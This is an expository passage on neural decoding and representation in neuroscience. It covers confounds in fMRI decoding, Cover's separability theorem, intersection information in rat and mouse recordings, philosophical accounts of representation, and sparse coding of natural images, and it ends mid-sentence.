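Experimenters often try to prevent this by choosing tasks that are equally hard on average, but a decoder can still pick up differences in difficulty within each person. Suppose 20 people follow two rules, and ten find rule A harder while the other ten find rule B harder. In some region, each person's activity is 2 units higher under the rule they find harder. A standard fMRI analysis averages the difference between A and B over the group. Ten differences of +2 and ten of −2 average to zero, so the analysis correctly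 finds no effect of the rule. A decoder fitted to each person separately can use the difference in either direction. If it reaches 60% accuracy for everyone, the group average is also 60%, and the region seems to represent the rule. Woolgar, Golland and Bode explain that accuracy has no direction, so opposite effects in different people don't cancel out.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, decoded from the prefrontal cortex which rule people were following, as several other groups had done. When they controlled for differences in reaction time, they could no longer decode the rule. They object to the claim that a region represents a variable, but they say, in a passage that Discover quotes in *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems*, that claims of the form "Brain region A can predict behavior Y" are unproblematic.

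Other results have survived such checks. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, participants responded more slowly in a task about themselves than in one about another person. Decoders using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished self from other with 63% accuracy, but slow blocks of trials from fast ones with only 52% accuracy, no better than chance. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* likewise reports that brain activity still reflected reward and difficulty after the researchers removed the effect of reaction time. Reaction time therefore explains some results but not others, and a decoder's score doesn't show which. Researchers can also only check for confounds they have thought of and measured. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of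 neuroimaging data*, regard uncertainty about the source of the decoded information as a fundamental limitation of the method.

### Why "linear" is a weak restriction

A linear decoder may sound too simple to exploit arbitrary differences. That is true when it reads a few neurons, but not when it reads hundreds of neurons or voxels. Suppose an experimenter has *P* response patterns in a space with *N* axes, one for each neuron or voxel, and gives each pattern one of two labels. There are 2ᴾ ways to do this. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published a formula for the number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

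*C*(*P*, *N*) = 2 × [(*P*−1 choose 0) + (*P*−1 choose 1) + … + (*P*−1 choose *N*−1)]

Here "*a* choose *b*" is the number of ways to pick *b* items out of *a*. The formula requires the patterns to be in general position, which rules out special alignments. In three dimensions, for example, no three patterns can lie in the same plane through the origin.

The proof adds the patterns one at a time. Take any separable labelling of the first *P* patterns. The new pattern falls on one side or the other of the boundary, so at least one label is possible for it. Both are possible if some boundary for that labelling can pass exactly through the new pattern, because a slight tilt then puts the pattern on either side. Having to pass through the new pattern costs the boundary one dimension of freedom, so this happens for *C*(*P*, *N*−1) of the labellings. Therefore

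*C*(*P*+1, *N*) = *C*(*P*, *N*) + *C*(*P*, *N*−1)

and repeating this step from a single pattern gives the formula. If *P* is at most *N*, the terms in the bracket add up to 2ᴾ⁻¹, and every labelling is separable. If *P* is 2*N*, the bracket contains exactly half of a symmetrical set of terms, so half of the labellings are separable. With large *N*, the share drops steeply around that point:

| Number of patterns | Separable labellings, *N* = 10 | Separable labellings, *N* = 100 |
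|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5*N* | 91% | Over 99.99% |
| 2*N* | 50% | 50% |
| 3*N* | 3% | Under 0.00001% |

An adjustable threshold gives a decoder the equivalent of one more axis, so two neurons with a threshold count as *N* = 3. For four patterns, the formula then gives 14 separable labellings out of 16, the same number as in the example of the cat, the dog and the two rules.

Many fMRI experiments have enough voxels, relative to the number of patterns being classified, that a flat boundary can separate the patterns under any labelling. Freeman and colleagues had only 16 orientations to classify, and they describe their number of voxels as large even compared with the 224 to 288 response patterns they measured in each session. With 200 voxels and 20 photographs in general position, a flat boundary exists for each of the 1,048,576 ways to sort the photographs into two classes,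 including ways unrelated to what the photographs show.

Testing on held-out trials does not remove this problem if they repeat the same photographs, as in the earlier example of one cat and one dog. If the noise is low enough, a decoder trained on arbitrary labels will also succeed on those trials, but it would perform at chance on new photographs. Success on new conditions is therefore much better evidence that the activity reflects the category itself. For the same reason, some researchers who probe language models use random labels as a control.

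The theorem concerns only whether a boundary exists, and a boundary that passes very close to the average patterns is useless when responses are noisy. Real responses also tend to vary along fewer independent directions than there are voxels, which lowers the effective *N*. This may be why Hung and colleagues' decoders did substantially worse on random groups of pictures than on natural ones.

New conditions are also informative only if they separate the variable of interest from its rivals. If Roth and colleagues had tested their decoder on gratings with new spacing but the same edges, it might well have passed. It failed when they changed the edges, the change that could distinguish the two explanations.

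### How well the replies hold up

Some neuroscientists reply that no careful scientist believes the dictum. This reply denies that people make the inference but doesn't defend it. The dictum is common, though not universal. Ritchie and colleagues list six studies and reviews that state or imply it. One is by Hung and colleagues, who were cautious about how the brain reads IT but also wrote that their approach could characterise the information represented in an area. A later methods paper, *Canonical template tracking*, says that above-chance decoding "informs us of the *content* of brain representations". But Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) call representation a functional interpretation and set more than one requirement for it. Ritchie and colleagues also point to studies that decode shapes or remembered gratings from V1 to learn about feedback or memory, and make no claim about what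 V1 represents.

A more substantial reply is that accuracy comes in degrees, so the areas with the best decoding may be the best candidates for representing a feature. The motion results count against this, and so do results on colour. Brouwer and Heeger (2009) found that decoders were most accurate at identifying the colour a person was viewing when they used activity in V1. But similar-looking colours evoked similar patterns in the visual areas V4 and VO1, but not in V1. The reply also implies that poor decoding is evidence against representation, yet fMRI decoders have failed to find face identity in an area where single cells clearly carry it. Comparing accuracy is more reasonable when the areas are matched for number of recorded cells and amount of noise. Even then, Majaj and colleagues learned more from which tests were hard for each area's decoder than from how accurate it was.

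The most promising reply is to tie the decoder to behaviour. If an area's activity predicts a person's successes and errors, it is more likely to contribute to them. Williams and colleagues found in 2007 that shape information could be decoded from two areas, but only one carried more of it on trials that people got right. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because information in one area can be correlated with the information the brain uses elsewhere. They point out that V1 activity can predict whether a person sees a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as orientation. In their view, V1 influences the later processing that determines what the person reports.

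That example is less decisive than they suggest. If V1's activity differs when a person sees the illusion, and the difference affects later processing, that activity comes close to meeting their own definition of a representation. They can answer that the effect may not depend on the *information* about the illusion, but a correlation with behaviour can't show whether it does. Their broader point about correlated information still holds.

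### Predicting behaviour from distances

Ritchie and colleagues want to repair the inference from decoding to representation rather than abandon it. A decoder's score depends on what the experimenter's method can extract, which may differ from what the brain extracts to guide behaviour. They therefore propose to treat the arrangement of activity patterns as a psychological model and test whether distances within it predict behaviour.

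In the simplest version, experimenters measure how different the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli and compare these distances with people's judgements of how different the stimuli are. This tests more than whether a decoder can separate the stimuli. Brouwer and Heeger's V1 decoder had the highest accuracy, but distances between V1's response patterns did not match perceived colour, so V1 would fail this test and V4 would pass it. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which people rated the similarity of images of living and non-living things. In the brain areas whose activity matched these ratings, the images seemed to lie along a continuum of animacy, with no sharp break between the two categories. A decoder trained only to separate living from non-living things would not have revealed this continuum.

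Another version predicts reaction times. In signal detection theory, a standard model of simple decisions, an observer compares the evidence with a criterion, which plays the same role as a decoder's boundary. Decisions are easier when the evidence is far from the criterion, so people should respond faster. Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found this pattern in two studies, one using fMRI and the other using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces. People responded faster to stimuli whose activity patterns lay further from the decoder's boundary.

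Ritchie and colleagues argue that in such studies the information is unlikely to be in the wrong format, because its format predicts the behaviour. They don't claim that the results are enough to establish representation, and that caution is justified. In the earlier example of two neurons, the experimenter's decoder had the weights (2, 1) and a threshold of 17.5. The animal's choices could depend instead on a cell with the weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 6.

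| Response of the two neurons | Distance from the decoder's threshold | Distance from the cell's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 and 5.1 | 0.9 standard deviations | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 9 and 7 | 3.4 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |

Both readers predict a faster choice for the second response. If the noise in each neuron is independent and of equal size, the correlation between the fluctuations of two weighted sums is the cosine of the angle between their weights. Here that is 2/√5, or 0.89, so the experimenter's distances would predict the animal's reaction times quite well even though the animal ignored the second neuron. If the animal instead relied on a cell with the weights (1, −2), the correlation would be 0 and the distances would not predict its reaction times. The test can therefore rule out readers very different from the decoder, but not similar ones.

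Reaction time is also one of the confounds that experimenters try to remove. If a region only became more active the longer a person worked, and one category were harder than the other, a decoder would learn to label high activity as the harder category, and its distances would be related to reaction time. Looking at each category separately can expose this. If distance from the boundary reflects the strength of the evidence, responses should be faster further from the boundary on both sides. In the region that tracks only time on task, they would be faster further out on the easy side but slower further out on the hard side. An area that only receives a copy of the relevant activity would pass even this check, because its distances would be the same as those in the area whose activity the brain uses.

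## The view that a neural code is what the animal reads out

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) define a neural code partly by its use, rather than inferring use from successful decoding. They reserve the term for features of activity whose information about the stimulus drives the animal's choice. An experimenter may therefore be able to decode the stimulus perfectly from population activity that is not a neural code for the task.

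A "feature" is anything an experimenter can compute from the recorded activity, such as a spike count, the time of a neuron's first spike or a weighted sum over a population. Panzeri and colleagues divide a perceptual decision into sensory coding, in which the stimulus affects the features, and readout, in which the features affect the choice. Some features take part in only one of these. For example, spike timing may differ between two stimuli even though the downstream cells respond only to the number of spikes. Activity that reflects attention may influence the choice without carrying information about the stimulus. A feature must take part in both sensory coding and readout to help the animal choose correctly, but taking part in both doesn't guarantee that it helps.

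### Stimulus boundaries and choice boundaries

Panzeri and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that sees a green or a blue stimulus and must move left for green and right for blue. The experimenter records when two neurons fire their first spikes, and both fire earlier for green. Suppose each neuron fires on average 40 milliseconds after a green stimulus appears and 50 milliseconds after a blue one, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Each trial can be plotted as a point on a graph with the two times as axes. The stimulus boundary is the line that best separates the colours, and it runs through the points where the two times add up to 90 milliseconds. The choice boundary is a second line that separates the trials on which the animal moves left from those on which it moves right.

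The animal's brain may have no independent signal of when the stimulus appeared. It could then use only the difference between the two spike times, for example by moving left whenever the first neuron fires before the second. The choice boundary would be at right angles to the stimulus boundary, and the animal would be guessing, because the average difference is zero for both colours. Yet an experimenter who tested separately for information about colour and about choice would find both. Each neuron's spike time would predict the colour, and it would also predict the choice, even with the colour held constant, as in studies of choice correlations.

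If the downstream cells instead receive input from the first neuron only, the boundaries are partly aligned. If the cells add the two times, the boundaries coincide. The experimenter's decoder, which uses the sum, is right on 92% of trials in all three cases.

| What the choice depends on | Angle between boundaries | Animal correct | Decoder and animal both correct | Both correct if their errors were unrelated |
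|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the times | 90° | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| First neuron's time | 45° | 84% | 81% | 78% |
| Sum of the times | 0° | 92% | 92% | 85% |

Panzeri and colleagues use the term "intersection information" for the share of trials on which the decoder and the animal are both correct. The last column of the table gives its chance level, which is the decoder's accuracy multiplied by the animal's.

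The older method compares averages. Experimenters make the stimuli harder to distinguish and check whether the decoder's accuracy falls along with the animal's. But suppose the animal in the first case also used spike counts, which differ between the colours. As the colours became harder to distinguish, both the counts and the spike times would become less informative, so the accuracy of the animal and of a spike-time decoder would fall together. The two accuracy curves would match even though the animal used none of the colour information in the spike times to choose. To rule this out, experimenters have to check whether the animal tends to be wrong on the same trials as the decoder.

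### Comparing errors trial by trial

Suppose that features A and B each let a decoder identify the stimulus on 80% of trials, and that the animal is right on 84%. In 1,000 trials, the results might look like this:

| | Trials | Animal right | Animal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A decodes correctly | 800 | 720 (90%) | 80 |
| Feature A decodes wrongly | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 |
| Feature B decodes correctly | 800 | 672 (84%) | 128 |
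| Feature B decodes wrongly | 200 | 168 (84%) | 32 |

Features A and B have the same decoding accuracy, but their errors distinguish them. Decoding from A fails on half of the 160 trials the animal gets wrong. Decoding from B fails on a fifth of them, which is its usual error rate. The intersection information is 0.72 for A and 0.672 for B, and chance for both is 0.8 × 0.84, or 0.672. The animal does no worse when decoding from B fails, so it probably doesn't rely on B.

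The test works only if the animal makes mistakes. If it were right on every trial, its choice would always match the stimulus, and any feature that carried information about the stimulus would carry the same information about the choice.

### Intersection information in bits

This test depends on which decoder the experimenter picks. It also reduces each response to a single best guess and ignores how strongly the response favoured that guess. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, developed a version that works directly from the probabilities of each combination of stimulus *S*, response *R* and choice *C*. They start with everything that the stimulus and the response together reveal about the choice, and divide it into four parts:

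- **Shared information** is available from either the stimulus or the response alone.
- **Information unique to the stimulus** affects the choice but is missing from the recorded activity.
- **Information unique to the response** comes from sources such as attention or a preference for one side.
- **Complementary information** is available only to someone who knows both the stimulus and the response.

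The shared part, *SI*(*C*: {*S*; *R*}), seems to be what the experimenter wants, but it can be positive when the response carries no information about the stimulus. Suppose that an animal moves right only if the stimulus is blue and it is paying attention, and that the recorded activity reflects attention alone. The stimulus and the activity are independent, but each makes a move to the right more or less likely, and the formula counts some of this as shared. Pica and colleagues therefore add a second term and take the smaller of the two:

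*I*_II(*S*; *R*; *C*) = min{ *SI*(*C*: {*S*; *R*}), *SI*(*S*: {*R*; *C*}) }

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share. The second is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. In the attention example the second term is zero, because the response carries no information about the stimulus. The result cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables, so it is also zero when the boundaries are at right angles, which makes the choice unrelated to the stimulus.

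A feature can have a value above zero even if the animal doesn't read it out, because the feature follows the stimulus and the stimulus predicts the choice. If the two stimuli are equally common and the errors are symmetrical, the formula gives feature A 0.28 bits, which is all of its stimulus information, and feature B 0.12 bits, even though B's errors are unrelated to the animal's. To find out how much of a measured value arises this way, an experimenter can shuffle the responses among trials with the same stimulus and recalculate the measure.

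### Textures in rats and sounds in mice

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to two sets of recordings. The first came from rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers, and covered 299 cells in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses the millisecond timing of spikes or only their number over tens of milliseconds. For each trial, the researchers calculated a timing score, which weighted spikes by when they occurred, and a rate score, which weighted them all equally. The two scores were almost uncorrelated.

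In the second set, mice heard a sound from the left or right and turned towards it in a virtual maze. The recordings came from 329 neurons in the auditory cortex and 384 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement. The averages are in thousandths of a bit:

| Recording | Stimulus information | Choice information | Intersection information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 |
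| Rats, spike rate | 8.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mice, auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Mice, posterior parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

In the rats, timing and rate carried about the same amount of stimulus information, meaning information about texture. But Pica and colleagues found that intersection information was about 80% of the stimulus information for timing and 30% for rate, and they conclude that the rats' brains read out timing more efficiently.

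The 30% could arise even if the rats did not use rate. In a task with two equally common stimuli, a weakly informative feature whose errors are unrelated to the animal's would still score about (2*p* − 1)² of its stimulus information, where *p* is the animal's accuracy. The rats were right on 76.9% of trials, which gives 29%. Panzeri and colleagues had concluded from an earlier analysis of this experiment that the rats used both timing and rate. These figures support that conclusion much better for timing than for rate. Timing also carried more information about the choice than about the texture, so part of its relationship with the choice must have come from something else, perhaps differences in how the rats moved their whiskers.

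The auditory and parietal cortices of the mice did not differ significantly in stimulus information, but intersection information was 73% of stimulus information in the parietal cortex and 24% in the auditory cortex. Pica and colleagues suggest that the measure can identify areas that turn sensory information into a choice. Ranking areas by stimulus information would instead favour sensory areas, and ranking them by choice information would favour motor areas. The evidence for the difference in the ratio is only moderately strong (*p* < 0.03 in a one-tailed test). The two absolute values, 2.3 and 3.6, each have a stated uncertainty of 0.8, although the researchers report a highly significant difference between them.

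### Features that accompany the one in use

Neither version of the measure can rule out a feature that is only correlated with the signal the animal uses. Suppose the animal relies on feature A, and a feature D in another area matches A on 90% of trials but is not read by anything. D would still decode the stimulus correctly on 74% of trials, and the animal would be right on 89% of those trials and only 69% of the others. The intersection information would be 0.66, above the chance level of 0.62.

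To discover this, an experimenter would have to record both features and find that adding D to A does not raise the intersection information. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a response that transmits information to the choice from one that only correlates with areas that do. More generally, Pohl and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause. For this reason, Panzeri and colleagues treat the statistics as a way to form hypotheses, which experimenters must then test by changing the activity directly.

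### Whether a representation needs a user

Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a state can represent something just by carrying information about it. Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's (1981), define a representation by the information it carries. Ruth Millikan's theory (1989) defines a representation by its function for a consumer, the part of the system that uses it.

One argument for requiring a consumer is that too many things carry information for that alone to make them representations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a purely informational definition implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Another argument is that requiring use makes error easy to describe. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system seems to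 misrepresent where the object is, but its activity carries as much information about the location as before. If representation also depends on use, the error is that the activity causes a reach that would be appropriate if the object were on the other side.

Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes activity patterns that vary with something of interest from states that carry information for a user, and suggests that the second notion could connect descriptions of neural mechanisms with descriptions of behaviour. Pohl and colleagues also expect the brain to use the information in a representation, citing *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), by Baker, Lansdell and Kording. *Representation with a capital 'R'* (2024) reserves the capital letter for states with a functional use within a system. It criticizes encoding models and comparisons of similarity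 between response patterns for failing to capture this use, and calls for explicit models of the readout.

A recent informational account takes the opposite approach. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose that a pattern of activity *h* represents a signal *s* whenever

*s* = π(*h*),

where π is any procedure for recovering a signal from activity. It may be a person's report or an experimenter's decoder. This definition allows for error without requiring a consumer. If someone takes a rope for a snake and reports a snake, π(*h*) is "snake" while the true signal is "rope". It also covers dreams, in which activity can represent a dog with no dog present.

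Onoo and colleagues tested how much the internal activity of image-recognition networks can change before the input can no longer be recovered. They added noise to the activity, then searched for an image that would produce the altered activity. In the lower and middle layers of one network, VGG19, they could reconstruct the original image accurately even when the correlation between the altered and original activity was only 0.3. A single image therefore corresponds to a large region of activity patterns.

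The search requires running the lower part of the network repeatedly on candidate images, which the network's later layers cannot do. It therefore shows that the information survives, but not that later layers use it. The definition also makes content depend on the choice of π. If π is a person's report, the account is close to those that require the information to be used, but if π can be any decoder, even the retina represents object identity. Onoo and colleagues accept that their definition is this broad, and say that allowing any readout is a difference between their proposal and that of Panzeri and colleagues.

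### Brette's objection to coding

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, questioned whether neuroscientists should describe the brain in terms of codes. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replied to the many commentaries that followed. An experimenter's decoder turns activity back into a property of the stimulus, such as its colour, whereas the brain turns activity into more activity and eventually into movement. Brette therefore regards "decoding" by the brain as a metaphor, and rejects even the cautious proposal to study what the brain, rather than the experimenter, can decode. A coded message needs a reader who already understands what it stands for. If that reader's understanding consists of more coded messages, those messages need another reader, and so on without end.

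Panzeri and colleagues' definition avoids that regress. A downstream cell can affect the choice through its weights and threshold without understanding anything, and the test is only whether the choice depends on the information. The definition is more vulnerable to Brette's argument about causes. It assumes a chain from stimulus to activity to choice, whereas Brette holds that the brain and its environment continually affect each other, and that explanations must refer to the organization of the whole system. In the whisker experiment, for example, the rat's own movements help produce the activity that the experimenter treats as a response to the texture. An experiment with fixed stimuli and two possible answers limits this problem, but most behaviour has no such structure.

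Defenders of the coding metaphor say it has been productive. The commentator Garson argues that the physiologist Edgar Adrian needed it in the early twentieth century to ask how patterns of stimulation relate to patterns of firing. Brette answers that scientists study the relation between atmospheric pressure and rain without supposing that one encodes the other. But he accepts the language of communication for some problems, such as how the eye converts light into neural signals.

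### The case for a looser usage

Baker and colleagues distinguish three uses of "representation": states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Each sense suits different research, so they do not consider the stricter ones more correct. An engineer building a device that moves a robotic arm from brain activity needs decodable information about the intended movement, whether or not the brain currently uses that activity. A researcher can also compare the format of information in two brain areas without knowing what reads it.

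The strict definition can also exclude too much. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold in memory an item that the animal ends up not needing. That activity never affects the choice, so by Panzeri and colleagues' definition it is not part of the neural code for the task, though most neuroscientists would say it represents the item. A broader requirement, that some other part of the brain uses the activity, would include it but would be harder to test. Evidence that an animal uses certain neurons can also leave it unclear what they represent. Researchers have identified neurons that frogs rely on to detect prey, for example, but still debate what those neurons represent.

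Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, argue that some ambiguity in the term is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists want representations to explain abilities such as perception and memory, but do not yet know whether the explanation involves single neurons, networks or changes in activity over time. A strict definition could rule out the correct explanation. This is a good reason to leave the term loosely defined during research, but it does not justify treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

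Researchers seem unsure what the word "representation" commits them to. In Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery discuss their survey of about 800 researchers. When asked whether brain activity in an example represented a stimulus, many chose the middle of the scale. Neuroscientists were also very reluctant to say activity could misrepresent something. Favela would abandon the term. In the same discussion, Cao would let neuroscientists keep using it for activity that has little to do with mental representation. Cao objects only when they switch between the two meanings and present the result as an explanation of the mind.

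## Sparse coding of natural images and whether the cortex uses it

Neuroscientists can also study codes by starting from the images an animal sees instead of from recorded activity. They work out which code would suit those images, then check whether neurons match it. The best-known proposal of this kind is that the visual cortex uses a sparse code, in which only a few of many units are strongly active for any one image.

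The proposal combines three claims that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that neurons respond sparsely to natural images, that the cortex optimises the sparseness of its code, and that later areas rely on the few strongly active cells. Sparse activity does not necessarily mean that an area implements a sparse-coding scheme, as Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. Very selective neurons will be quiet most of the time, whatever the reason for their selectivity. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), however, cites recordings of sparse responses in V1 and IT as direct evidence that the brain operates with sparse codes.

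### What a sparse code would gain

Beyeler and colleagues place sparse codes between two extremes. In a local code, each neuron represents one thing, so *N* neurons can distinguish only *N* things. In a dense code, every neuron helps represent everything. If each neuron has *M* levels of activity, *N* neurons can produce *Mᴺ* patterns, but the patterns interfere with each other because they share all their neurons. With 100 neurons that are either on or off, a local code can distinguish 100 images, a code with exactly five active neurons can distinguish about 75 million, and a dense code can distinguish about 10³⁰.

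The energy that spikes use also limits how many neurons can be active at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that, given this limit, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any brain area should be substantially active at the same time.

The structure of natural images provides another argument for sparse coding. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a code that represented each pixel separately would be redundant. In the mid-twentieth century Horace Barlow proposed that early sensory neurons remove such redundancy. Removing correlations between pairs of pixels doesn't eliminate all of it, because an edge lines up many pixels at once. In 1994 David Field argued that a code can exploit this structure if each unit is silent for most images and fires strongly only when its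 preferred feature is present.

### Learning a code from photographs

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this argument into an algorithm. They describe a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns, called basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *aᵢ* *φᵢ*(*x*, *y*)

Here *I* is the brightness at each pixel, the basis function *φᵢ* is a pattern that stays the same for all images, and the coefficient *aᵢ* is the amount of that pattern in the patch. Only the coefficients change from one image to the next. If each basis function belongs to one model neuron, its coefficient is that neuron's activity.

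Many sets of basis functions can describe every possible patch. An older method, principal component analysis, picks a set that captures the most variance and has uncorrelated coefficients. Applied to photographs, it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which look nothing like what cortical neurons respond to. Olshausen and Field note that it produces identical-looking patterns from random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs. Since such noise lacks edges, the method must be insensitive to them.

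Olshausen and Field instead look for the basis functions and coefficients that minimise

*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *aᵢ* *φᵢ*(*x*, *y*)]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*aᵢ*/*σ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, *λ* sets its importance, and *σ* is a scaling constant. The function *S* can take several forms, including |*x*| and log(1 + *x*²), which gave similar results. All of them penalize activity less when it is concentrated in a few units than when it is spread out. For example, two units active at 1 have the same sum of squares as one unit active at √2, but their total penalty is 2 rather than 1.41 with |*x*|, and 1.39 rather than 1.10 with log(1 + *x*²).

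The penalty can also be read as a prior belief that most coefficients are close to zero. Minimising *E* is then equivalent to finding the most probable coefficients under that prior. Lewicki and Sejnowski built on this reading in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, deriving a learning algorithm from a probabilistic model of the data.

Training alternates between two steps:

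1. **Find the coefficients.** The algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and, for each image, adjusts every coefficient until *E* stops falling. A coefficient changes at the rate *bᵢ* − Σⱼ *Cᵢⱼaⱼ* − (*λ*/*σ*)*S*′(*aᵢ*/*σ*). Here *bᵢ* measures how well basis function *i* matches the image, and *Cᵢⱼ* measures how much basis functions *i* and *j* overlap. A unit is thus driven by the image, held back by active units with similar basis functions, and pulled towards zero by the penalty.
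2. **Adjust the basis functions.** With the coefficients fixed, the algorithm changes each basis function in proportion to *aᵢ* multiplied by the remaining error, averaged over many images. Units that were active when the reconstruction was poor change the most.

The algorithm also rescales the basis functions to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Otherwise it could avoid the penalty by steadily enlarging the basis functions and shrinking the coefficients.

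Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The basis functions started out random, but after about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of them had become small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, V1 neurons that respond to light and dark bars of a particular orientation at a particular place. (A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field, and the pattern of light within it, that affects its firing.) The learned fields were less elongated, however. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real simple cells.

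The objective has no term for edges or orientation. When Olshausen and Field trained the algorithm on artificial images made of a few random bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used a few overlaid gratings, it learned gratings. The oriented patches therefore come from the structure of natural images. Olshausen and Field conclude that preserving information and keeping activity sparse are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They leave other properties unexplained, such as selectivity for the direction of motion, as well as the more complex responses of later neurons. Researchers have since adapted the same combination of reconstruction error and activity penalty to language models as sparse autoencoders.

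### Three basis vectors and a two-pixel image

An image with two pixels is enough to show how a sparse code differs from plain filtering, in which each unit only measures how well its pattern matches the image. Take three basis functions:

*φ₁* = (1, 0), *φ₂* = (0, 1), *φ₃* = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71)

There are more basis functions than pixels, so the set is "overcomplete" and each image has many exact codes. The image (1, 1), with both pixels lit, can be rebuilt from *φ₁* and *φ₂* with two coefficients of 1, or from *φ₃* alone with one coefficient of 1.41. Mixtures of the two also work. If *S* is |*x*|, the penalty is 2 for the pair and 1.41 for the single unit, and mixtures fall in between. The sparse code is therefore (0, 0, 1.41). (The algorithm would settle slightly below 1.41, because it accepts a small error in return for a lower penalty.)

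Plain filtering activates all three units, with outputs of 1, 1 and 1.41. Adding the basis functions in those amounts gives (2, 2), an image twice as bright as the original, because *φ₃* duplicates what *φ₁* and *φ₂* already represent. In the sparse code, competition between the units prevents this. The overlap between *φ₁* and *φ₃* is 0.71, so when the third unit is active at 1.41, it subtracts 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 from the drive to the first unit, reducing it to zero.

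| Image | Plain filtering | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0, 0, 2.83 |
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 2.12 | 3, 0, 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, 2.12 | 0, 3, 0 |

Encoding an image this way is nonlinear. The image (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its sparse code is not the sum of their codes. Decoding is linear, because the left pixel's brightness is always *a₁* + 0.71*a₃* and the right pixel's is always *a₂* + 0.71*a₃*. The same holds for codes with hundreds of units, as Młynarski and Tkačik (2022) note in *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*. Neurons must inhibit one another to find the code, but a weighted sum of their activity recovers the image. Olshausen and Field (1997) suggest in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that this inhibition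 could explain why real simple cells' responses deviate slightly from linear filtering.

Reconstructing an image from V1 with a linear decoder does not show that V1 uses a sparse code, because the image can also be linearly decoded from the plain filter outputs. The two codes differ in what else a weighted sum can extract. Suppose a downstream neuron should respond when both pixels are lit, as in (1, 1) and (2, 2), but not when only one is, as in (3, 0) and (0, 3). In the sparse code, it can read the third unit. No weighted sum of the filter outputs can separate the two cases, because each output is itself a weighted sum of the pixels, and both pairs of images have the same midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), so any weighted sum has the same average over each pair. Competition between units puts some information into a simpler format, as the pair cells do in the example of the four light receptors.

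### How sparse the responses are

Tang and colleagues made the first direct measurement of sparseness in a large population of neurons in awake monkeys. They used calcium imaging to record 1,225 cells in one monkey and 982 in another, in a layer near the surface of V1, while the monkeys viewed 2,250 patches of natural photographs. On average, 0.49% of the cells in the first monkey (about six) and 0.42% in the second (about four) responded to a given image at more than half of their peak. Most cells responded strongly to at least one image, and some had very specific preferences, such as one that responded best when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell in its receptive field.

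The 0.5% figure depends on the threshold for counting a cell as active. A cell's peak is its strongest response to any of the 2,250 images, so a cell that reached 40% of its peak for hundreds of images would count as inactive for all of those hundreds.

Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, used a different criterion in mice, counting a cell as responsive to an image if its average response was statistically significant and its fluorescence rose by more than 10%. In anaesthetised mice that saw 200 images, 85% of V1 cells responded to the images in general, but only 2.5% responded to any given image. In awake mice the figures were 82% and 1.5%. In the anaesthetised mice, 12.5% of cells responded to each direction of a moving grating, so the low figures for single images don't mean that the cells were in poor condition.

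A common index of sparseness avoids thresholds. For *N* neurons with responses *rᵢ*, it is

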